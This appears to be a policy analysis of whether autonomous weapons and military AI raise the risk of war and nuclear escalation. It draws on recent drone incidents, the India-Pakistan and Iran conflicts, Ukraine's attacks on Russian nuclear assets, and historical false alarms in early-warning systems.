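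The number of drones that entered Poland is strong evidence of intent only if any accidental strays would have gone off course independently. Russia launched around 400 drones that night. If each had a 1% chance of straying because of a separate fault, such as a bad motor, about four would have ended up in Poland, and as many as 19 would be extremely unlikely. But jamming or false satellite-navigation signals could have pushed a whole group off course at once, much as one software fault could make an entire fleet misfire. Polish officials judged the incursion deliberate, and they may well be right, but the number of drones alone cannot prove it.

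Poland responded with restraint, asking for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member may request when it feels threatened. NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank, but no ally struck Russia or Belarus.

Nine days later, three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Allied jets intercepted them but did not fire. The contrast with Poland fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that officers are far more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed jet. But the comparison is imperfect because the MiGs flew over the sea and soon left, while the drones were heading inland over villages and might have carried explosives.

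Allies have not always fired at drones. On 13 September Romanian F-16 pilots followed a Russian drone that stayed in Romania's airspace for about 50 minutes, and let it leave because of the risk to people on the ground. Later that month drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours, and Danish police could not say who had flown them. In November another drone flew far into Romania before crashing. In December a Turkish F-16 shot down a drone approaching from the Black Sea. Turkey's defence ministry described the drone as out of control.

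None of these incidents spread the war to NATO, but they put armed allied jets and Russian aircraft in the same places more often. The missile that apparently hit the house in Wyryki also shows that shooting down a harmless decoy can be dangerous. If Polish civilians had died there, their government might have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whose weapon had killed them.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

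The clash between India and Pakistan is the most relevant case for nuclear escalation, since both states have nuclear weapons and both used drones in large numbers. It began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The two governments dispute much of what followed, including who attacked whom on 8 May.

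| Date | Drones | Missiles and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Minor role | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir; Pakistan shoots down several Indian jets |
| 8 May | India sends Harop loitering munitions against air-defence radars, including at Lahore; Pakistan says it downs 25 | India says Pakistan fired missiles and drones at military sites overnight; Pakistan denies it |
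| Night of 8–9 May | India says Pakistan sent 300–400 drones to 36 places | Artillery fire continues in Kashmir |
| 10 May | Both sides report further drone attacks | India hits Pakistani airbases with missiles; Pakistan fires missiles at Indian bases; ceasefire that afternoon |

Some of the Indian weapons may have acted autonomously. The Israeli-made Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can home in on a radar's emissions by itself or let an operator choose a target from its video. Public accounts do not establish which method India used, but autonomous homing is plausible because the targets were radars. India identified some of the Pakistani drones as Turkish Songars, which are remotely piloted and can carry a gun. Governments and commanders decided on every wave of attacks.

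One reading is that drones kept the fighting limited. After losing jets on the first night, India could keep attacking without risking more pilots, and Pakistan could respond without immediately firing missiles at Indian cities or bases. Most of the drones did little damage, and each government could tell its public that it had hit back and that its air defences had stopped the enemy's attack. Both sides also had a couple of days to look for a way to end the fighting.

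The other reading is that the drones added a step to the escalation. Militaries often destroy air-defence radars before a bigger air attack, and Pakistan's commanders could not know whether one was coming. The drone flights also took the fighting well beyond Kashmir. Two days later Indian missiles hit Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's army and of the organisation that looks after its nuclear weapons. News then spread that the body in charge of those weapons would meet, but Pakistan's defence minister denied it.

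The order of events counts against a simple version of either reading. India opened the conflict with missiles and crewed aircraft, and that attack was more violent than the drone attacks of the next two days, so the fighting became less destructive before it became more destructive. Missile strikes on airbases still followed, so the drones did not replace them.

The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan is the closest available comparison without drones. After a suicide attack in Kashmir, Indian jets bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan responded with an air raid and captured an Indian pilot who had been shot down. It returned him within days, and the crisis faded. His capture could have inflamed the crisis, but returning him allowed Pakistan to make a conciliatory gesture that would not have been possible with a wrecked drone. The 2025 crisis was more severe, with more weapons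 used over a larger area. This cannot simply be attributed to drones, because the crisis also followed a different kind of attack and India had raised its own expectations of how it would respond.

The second reading seems slightly stronger for the attacks on radars, which made later strikes easier, and the first for the many small Pakistani drones, which mostly tested defences. Indian respondents in the CNAS survey were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, which is another reason not to count on restraint here.

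### The war on Iran, Maven and Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They had fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and their dispute over its nuclear programme and missiles was decades old. Nothing suggests that cheap drones or AI led either government to go to war.

Drones helped the war spread. Iran fired ballistic missiles and Shahed drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. The United States used LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone modelled on the Shahed, in combat for the first time. In their basic form, both are one-way drones that fly to coordinates a person has entered, so neither is an autonomous weapon. Their low price lets a state attack many places at once and wear down defences whose interceptors cost far more. Iran's missiles could reach the same countries, so the war would probably have become regional without drones, though perhaps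 with fewer attacks.

The argument about AI in the Iran war concerns Maven, a decision-support system built by the software company Palantir. The US military uses it to find targets, and people approve the attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the time for review could have been much longer, but targets added at the last minute could have had less. A person's approval means little if that person has no time to check whether the building in the picture still matches its database entry.

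One of the American strikes hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

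At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and Axios that American forces used Claude in the Iran operation for intelligence assessments, strike planning and simulating how battles might unfold. Hours earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

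These statements can all be true. If an old database listed the school as a military building, software could have processed the entry correctly and a person could have approved the strike in good faith. The officials' mention of ignored warnings suggests somebody had the information needed to stop it. The fault might then lie in how many targets the staff were trying to get through, partly because software can produce so many. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is a plausible but unconfirmed example of automation bias.

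Minab shows how similar decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can become, although it did not involve an autonomous weapon. Hiebert reports that when OpenAI agreed to replace Anthropic as a supplier, OpenAI's head of national security said that keeping its models in the cloud would prevent anyone from building them into weapons. A model in the cloud can still propose targets for weapons that people fire, and if those people approve nearly every target, the system starts to resemble what Bondar and Mande want to classify as an autonomous weapon.

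There is also no good evidence that the school strike widened the war. Iran began attacking Gulf states on the first day, in response to the war as a whole. Faster targeting may have mattered more by making the opening attack more intense. A government that loses 1,000 targets in a day has less time to consider a limited reply, and may conclude that its enemy wants to destroy it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

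Many articles date the first attack by an autonomous weapon to Libya in March 2020. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops' convoys. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

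The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel's wording leaves it unclear whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously, flew under remote control, or was merely able to attack on its own. The panel did not say that one had killed anybody, and it published no recovered software or flight records like those investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. STM, the manufacturer, said an operator must select the target and order the attack.

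The Kargu-2 incident may have happened as the headlines described, but there is too little public evidence to be sure, and even less to show any effect on escalation. Whatever the Kargu-2 did, it did not start or noticeably widen Libya's civil war, which had been going on for years. Turkey had already intervened, and Haftar's forces were retreating from an offensive that had failed for many reasons.

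### Taiwan and the South China Sea

Around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, states are quickly acquiring uncrewed systems, though they are not at war. American commanders have talked about filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to slow an invasion. In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it missed that target. Taiwan is buying tens of thousands of drones. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found prototypes of AI meant to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Prototypes and purchase orders do not show that weapons have been deployed, and many of the systems in these programmes are remotely piloted.

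Chinese military drones regularly fly near Taiwan. In January 2026, Taiwan reported one over Pratas, an island it holds in the South China Sea, and did not shoot it down. The United States has given the Philippines uncrewed boats to watch the waters that China also claims, but the most dangerous recent clashes there involved crewed vessels. Chinese coastguards injured a Filipino sailor at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024, and in August 2025 a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coastguard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal.

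The absence of a war over Taiwan could mean that drones help to deter an invasion, that they make no difference, or that they are adding to a danger that has not yet led to fighting. Fear of war is also one reason for buying drones, so their effect is as hard to isolate here as in Hung's study of drone ownership.

### What these cases cannot show

We can't observe how the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan would have gone without drones, or how the invasion of Ukraine would have gone without jamming. The closest substitute is to examine when leaders in each case decided to fight and what they knew at the time. This works fairly well for studying how wars start. Russia invaded before it had the autonomous drones it uses now, India acted after a massacre, and the United States and Israel had long-standing reasons to attack Iran. It is reasonable to conclude that autonomous weapons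 started none of these conflicts.

The method works much less well for explaining how wars grow. In Ukraine, long-range drones, satellite imagery, foreign supplies and determination all increased together, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the war's widening. War also speeds up the development of autonomous weapons. Armies that are short of soldiers, face heavy jamming and have plenty of targets for testing have strong reasons to build autonomous drones, so intense wars would contain more of these drones even if the drones had no effect on intensity. Cause and effect can also run both ways at once, as when Russian drone attacks lead Ukraine to automate its defences and Russia then automates its drones further to get past them.

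The choice of cases also biases the evidence, as it does with Nagorno-Karabakh, because reporters rarely write about attacks that a rival's drones deterred. Armed forces also conceal how their weapons work, so some attacks by autonomous weapons have probably been recorded as remotely piloted. Some ordinary drones may have been recorded as autonomous because their makers exaggerated what they could do.

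Above all, there are too few cases to show whether autonomous weapons make war more likely. Suppose ten pairs of hostile states each field such weapons for five years, and the weapons double each pair's yearly risk of war from 1% to 2%. The chance of seeing no war in that period would fall only from about 61% to 36%, so five peaceful years would be weak evidence that the weapons were harmless. The real record is shorter. Russia's V2U entered service in 2025, and the best-documented deaths from a drone that picked its own target occurred in July 2026, in a war already in its fifth year.

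## When conventional autonomous weapons threaten nuclear forces

An autonomous weapon with an ordinary explosive warhead could still raise the risk of nuclear war. In a conflict between nuclear-armed states, it might find and destroy the missile launchers, submarines or bombers that one side needs for retaliation, or the radars that would warn it of a nuclear attack. That side's leaders would then have to decide what to do with their remaining nuclear weapons and how long they could safely wait.

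A government that fears losing its second-strike capability can try to protect it in several ways, most of which carry risks. Dispersing missile launchers from their bases makes them harder to hit, but a rival may mistake the move for preparation to fire. If leaders delegate launch authority to commanders in the field, an attack on the capital can't prevent retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to spot a false alarm. In the worst case, leaders may use their weapons because they fear losing them.

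In their 2025 study for SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer examine how military AI could lead to nuclear escalation even if no state uses it in its nuclear systems. They argue that autonomy in conventional weapons may embolden the state that owns them as well as alarm its rivals. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, suggest that an attacker might be emboldened because it expects its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged the victim's nuclear forces. Both papers describe how escalation could happen but do not test their explanations.

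The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes a scenario in which a state demonstrates, in an exercise or a regional war, that its autonomous swarms can find and destroy missile launchers. Rivals might respond by putting more warheads on missiles they could launch on warning. In a crisis, they might also mistake a reconnaissance drone near a launcher for the start of an attack.

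### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a ballistic missile. Russia, China and North Korea all use them, because an enemy can look up the position of a missile silo years in advance but has to search for a truck. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, attribute the launchers' survival largely to the difficulty of finding them and following them long enough for a weapon to arrive. An attacker has to complete four steps:

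1. **Detect.** Satellites and drones collect images and radio signals, and software picks out possible launchers. AI probably helps most here, because it can search far more images than human analysts can. But suppose a country has 50 launchers and 100,000 other heavy vehicles. If the software finds 45 of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher, it also produces 100 false targets.
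2. **Track.** The attacker has to keep each launcher in view or find it again after it drives into a tunnel or forest. A satellite in low orbit passes over within minutes. A drone can stay longer, but only if air defences don't shoot it down.
3. **Pass on the location.** The sensor has to send the launcher's position to a weapon within range, possibly through jamming.
4. **Strike before it moves.** A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be almost 27 kilometres away, somewhere in an area of about 2,200 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would rule out much of it.

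An autonomous weapon could combine the last three steps. A loitering munition that spots a launcher 5 kilometres away can reach it in two minutes without first reporting to anyone. However, the attacker would have to get such a weapon close to every launcher at the same time, deep inside a defended country, without anyone noticing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz accepts that drones and AI could help to track launchers but doubts that they would make a disarming attack practical. So much could go wrong, especially if the other side was trying to hide its launchers, that an attacker would probably hesitate. The Arms Control Association is more worried, because swarms of reconnaissance drones and software that combines their data with satellite and radar data could reveal the launchers' routines. These views are compatible, because AI could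 make each launcher easier to find while leaving an attacker unsure of destroying them all.

### Finding a submarine

Submarines are harder to find. An attacker could place sensors in narrow stretches of sea, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out a submarine's faint sound. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks that finding even these would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. The Arms Control Association says that other methods, such as using lasers or detecting small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, are still immature.

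A line of sensors reveals only that a submarine has passed. Two hours later, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 1,300 square kilometres. After a day, the area is about 180,000 square kilometres, half the size of Germany. An underwater drone could try to follow the submarine, but small drones run on batteries, while most missile submarines are nuclear-powered and can stay at sea for months.

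Even a drone that kept up with a submarine would struggle to report the submarine's location, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The drone could surface to transmit and risk losing the submarine, or it could send sound signals, which carry little information and might reveal its presence.

An autonomous weapon could avoid this problem by attacking without reporting first. But a government planning to disarm its enemy would want to hit every submarine at about the same time, because sinking one would alert the others. It would have to either send each weapon the order through the same seawater or set the time of the attack in advance and give up most of its chance to cancel, which few leaders seem likely to accept.

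These obstacles are not permanent. Horowitz writes that faster progress in batteries, communications and strike weapons, as well as AI, would increase the danger to submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker can also avoid most of the problem by striking submarines in port, where drones don't need AI to find them. Starchak (2025) warns in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Russian missile submarines could be a target for drones while docked.

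### Why small arsenals are more exposed

Arsenal size matters because a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack. The table shows the outcomes if an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
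| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

The last column assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. In practice, many attacks could fail together because one satellite link was jammed, or succeed together because someone had stolen a list of the launchers' hiding places.

SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion qualitatively. It expects key parts of the second-strike capabilities of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, but smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks China is expanding its arsenal partly out of concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

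According to SIPRI, India and China typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake. A government that feared a sudden drone attack would have reason to abandon that practice. Horowitz expects the states that are least confident of surviving a first strike to be the most willing to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces. By reducing that confidence, conventional autonomous weapons could encourage the use of AI in nuclear command.

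### When conventional and nuclear forces share the same systems

An attacker may threaten nuclear forces without meaning to, because many radars, satellites, command links and weapons serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. SIPRI's examples include American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

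Suppose state A attacks a satellite so that state B's missile defences will miss A's conventional missiles. If B also uses the satellite to watch for nuclear attack, B's officers lose part of their nuclear warning in the middle of a war. They would see much the same thing if A were about to launch a nuclear strike. A intended only to win a conventional battle, so any nuclear response would be inadvertent escalation. India's 2025 attack on Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, raised a similar danger.

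Autonomous weapons could make such mistakes more likely. Before launching a weapon like the Harpy, its users would have to know which radars also had a nuclear role, and exclude them. The rival has good reason to keep that secret. The Arms Control Association warns that planning software with incomplete data might also give too little weight to the nuclear risks of striking a target. If the planning software and the weapons are both partly autonomous, it may be nobody's job to notice the mistake.

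### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars in 2024

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's early-warning system, which is designed to detect incoming nuclear missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the first attack, on 22 May, damaged at least one of two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. The second attack was at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire there but no visible damage to the radar.

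SIPRI writes that Ukraine used "AI-enabled" drones against bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Neither Liang nor Acton's *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) mentions AI in the radar attacks, and the drones hardly needed it, because an early-warning radar is a large building in a known place and a drone can fly to its coordinates. On the public evidence, the drones were not autonomous weapons.

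Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored their forces and weapons in the south. Acton calculated that Armavir could detect ballistic missiles over a small area that included Crimea, so it was at least slightly entangled in the war. But the American missiles Ukraine was firing at Crimea seemed to get through anyway. Orsk faces Kazakhstan and was of no obvious use to Russia in Ukraine.

Acton thought the strikes raised the risk of nuclear war, even though Russia had enough other sensors to limit the immediate damage. Russian leaders could expect further attacks, and might suspect that the United States had ordered these strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. If they trusted their warning system less, they might be more likely to act on a false alarm. A similar attack would probably have alarmed American leaders too. The first Trump administration explicitly threatened that it might use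 nuclear weapons if someone attacked an American warning radar.

Russia's official doctrine already allowed for nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton took this threat seriously, but he thought Russia was more likely to issue warnings or put its nuclear forces on higher alert than to use nuclear weapons, because a nuclear response would have been out of all proportion. On 3 June, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response", but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The United States said it had not encouraged strikes outside Ukraine and officially told Kyiv that it was concerned.

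That September, President Putin announced changes to the doctrine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, the 2020 version listed reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles as one condition for possible nuclear use. The new version would extend this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that crossed the Russian border. Russia also lowered the general threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, from a threat to "the very existence of the state" to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, according to the Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

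The radar strikes may have contributed to these changes, but nobody has shown that they caused them. SIPRI links the mention of drones to Russia's concern about a growing number of drone incursions. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* describes the new doctrine mainly as an attempt to scare NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and says the danger of nuclear use in the war has not increased.

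### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes how agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia for the operation, which took 18 months to plan. Trucks carried 117 small drones to places near five airbases, in wooden containers whose roofs opened by remote control. The attack on one base failed when munitions exploded on the way there.

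Ukraine's claims about AI were fairly modest. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* describes a combination of AI and manual control. Some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they reached a specific target. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums to hit the bombers' weak spots. The navigation software was ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists.

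People seem to have chosen the targets. The head of the security service, quoted in UNN's *Head of the SBU revealed some details*, said each operator had a particular aircraft to attack. According to Janes, operators probably steered the final approach over mobile networks. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Operation Spiderweb* describes the role of autonomy as unclear, and a few drones may have found their aircraft without help after losing contact. Even those drones would not count as autonomous weapons if a person had already selected the aircraft.

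The Security Service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes examined videos and satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft included seven Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and four medium-range Tu-22M3s. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives the same figures and finds no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other long-range nuclear bomber.

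This was a serious loss for Russia's air force but a small one for its nuclear deterrent. Starchak puts the combined Tu-95MS and Tu-160 fleets at 60 to 73 aircraft, and long-range bombers at 12–13% of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles. Losing seven bombers therefore removed a little over 1% of those delivery vehicles and left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched.

The new doctrine was in force by then, but Spiderweb did not clearly meet any of its conditions. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) contains three conditions that might seem to apply:

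| Condition for possible nuclear use | How Spiderweb compares |
|---|---|
| Attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Hit part of the nuclear forces, but left nearly all of them able to respond |
| A massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border | The drones took off inside Russia |
| A conventional attack that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity | Hard to argue for the loss of a dozen aircraft |

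Russian leaders could have interpreted these conditions more broadly. The document describes when nuclear use becomes possible, leaves the decision to the president and lists keeping adversaries uncertain as one of its principles. It also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear state as a joint attack by both, and Moscow could have used that provision to blame Washington.

Russia's defence ministry said its forces had repelled some of the attacks, but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two regions. President Trump said Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Independent reported that Russia bombarded Kyiv with drones days later. The bombardment is hard to count as retaliation, because Russia had sent 472 drones in its largest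 attack of the war to that point on the night before Spiderweb, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*.

Repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on the Engels airbase had already pushed Russian commanders to disperse some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where Spiderweb then destroyed them. Starchak writes that only four Russian airfields can host these aircraft permanently, so Russia had few other places to move them. Russia could keep some bombers ready for immediate take-off, but it lacks the warning satellites and radars to make that work reliably. It could also make up for its losses by building up its missile and submarine forces, but that buildup would be harder to monitor without working arms control.

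### What Russia's restraint proves

These attacks are strong evidence against the idea that a conventional attack on nuclear forces leads almost automatically to nuclear war. If Russia had a 90% chance of responding with nuclear weapons to each operation, there would be only a 1% chance of both passing without nuclear use. The evidence is much less useful for telling a small risk from a moderate one. Both would pass without nuclear use 98% of the time if the risk were 1% each time, and 81% of the time if it were 10%. Acton made much the same point after the radar strikes, when he warned that an uneventful outcome should not hide the danger.

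Russia also had unusually good reasons for restraint. Its attacker had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed up with a nuclear first strike. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine for years, and Starchak argues that this had made them conventional weapons in practice. The outcome could be different if American drones were destroying Chinese mobile launchers during a war over Taiwan, or if Pakistan lost a large part of its much smaller arsenal to India. Leaders in Beijing or Islamabad would have to consider whether a nuclear attack was next.

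It also mattered that Ukraine announced Spiderweb itself and released videos, so everyone knew who was responsible. Starchak asks how a state should identify its attacker if nobody claims responsibility. This could be especially difficult with autonomous weapons that send no signals back to an operator. As with spoofing, a third country or an armed group could exploit that difficulty to set two nuclear powers against each other.

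Spiderweb's success could also encourage more dangerous attacks. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Moscow had long insisted it might respond to attacks like this one with nuclear weapons, and that Kyiv went ahead anyway. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv may conclude from the lack of a major response that it can attack other parts of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia depends on its bombers for retaliation far less than on its missiles and submarines, so its restraint after Spiderweb is a poor guide to how it would react to losing those.

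## AI in nuclear early warning

When Ukrainian drones hit the warning radar at Armavir, Acton worried that Russian leaders with less trust in their sensors might be more likely to act on a false alarm. Computers can also cause false alarms without any attack. Officers in a warning centre have only minutes to judge whether a signal means incoming missiles. Decision-support AI, which is distinct from autonomous weapons, could help them judge faster and more accurately, but it could also make them more confident than the evidence justifies.

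### From a satellite signal to a leader's decision

The warning process is best documented for the United States. Its infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and its ground radars track missiles once they rise above the horizon. The timings below are approximate and assume a missile that takes about 30 minutes to arrive from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could do |
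|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines | Tell a missile from sunlight or a fire |
| 1–4 | Operators check the signal and judge how far to trust it | Compare it with earlier launches, spot faulty sensors |
| 4–10 | Senior officers confer, then reach and brief the president | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| 10–15 | Radars pick up the missiles, or fail to | Remove false tracks, predict where warheads will land |
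| 15–25 | The president decides | Summarise or compare options |
| 25–30 | The order goes out and crews launch | Check the links for faults or intruders |

A president who waited for the radars would have about ten minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having only six. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might land in 12 minutes. If officers needed four minutes to assess the warning, three to reach the president and five to send the order and launch, no time would be left for a decision. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles could arrive even sooner. These deadlines apply only to a state that plans to launch on warning.

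AI would save time mostly in checking and briefing. If software cut the operators' three minutes to one, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve. AI cannot speed up every step, because a satellite may not detect a missile until it has climbed above the clouds, and a radar cannot detect one that is still below the horizon.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways to make warnings more accurate. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. In 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Better recognition might have shown that the rocket was unlike a known missile, but Agahi points out that judging whether a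 launch is a threat also requires understanding the political and military situation.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had leaked into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighter jets took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him aboard. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and found within about six minutes that no satellite or radar had detected an attack.

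On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false alarm in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. These messages routinely carried zeros in the space for the number of attacking missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically, different command posts saw different attacks, and the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

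Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report hundreds of incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors had detected nothing. Gates dates this to the 1979 alarm, but that one happened during the day, so the story fits the June 1980 alarm better.

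On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write that he doubted the warning because there were suspiciously few missiles for an American first strike and ground radars had not detected them. Petrov was far from certain, and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

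*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That is possible, especially since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were terrible. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors could still have asked why radar had detected no missiles, and nobody knows what they would have done.

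In all three cases, officers checked the alarm against sensors that did not share the fault. The implausible pattern of the attack also helped them recognize the false alarms in 1980 and 1983. The pattern was less useful in 1979, because the test scenario was designed to look like a real attack.

Modern AI might have helped with some of these alarms. A program that checked for strange data would probably have flagged the random twos of 1980, although a simple error check would have done so too. In 1983, software could have rejected the reflections if its training examples had included similar ones. But AI might have made the 1979 alarm worse, because a system trained on simulated attacks would very likely have classified a simulated attack as real and so might have confirmed the false warning.

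### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in an ordinary hour is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack, or a little less than once a year. In 100 million such hours, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

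Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm (the prior), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Prior chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
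| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 99% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a big technical achievement, but in peacetime ten out of 11 alarms would still be false. Better detection hardly changes this, because even a system that caught every attack would leave the figure in the top row at about 1%.

The prior probability of attack matters much more. In a severe crisis, with a one in 1,000 chance of attack each hour, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91% of the time. But leaders don't know the true prior and have to estimate it from intelligence, their rival's behaviour and their own fears. If they wrongly believe the risk is that high, they will judge an alarm 91% likely to be real when the true chance is 1%. One ordinary false alarm could then mislead them, without any other failure in the satellites or software.

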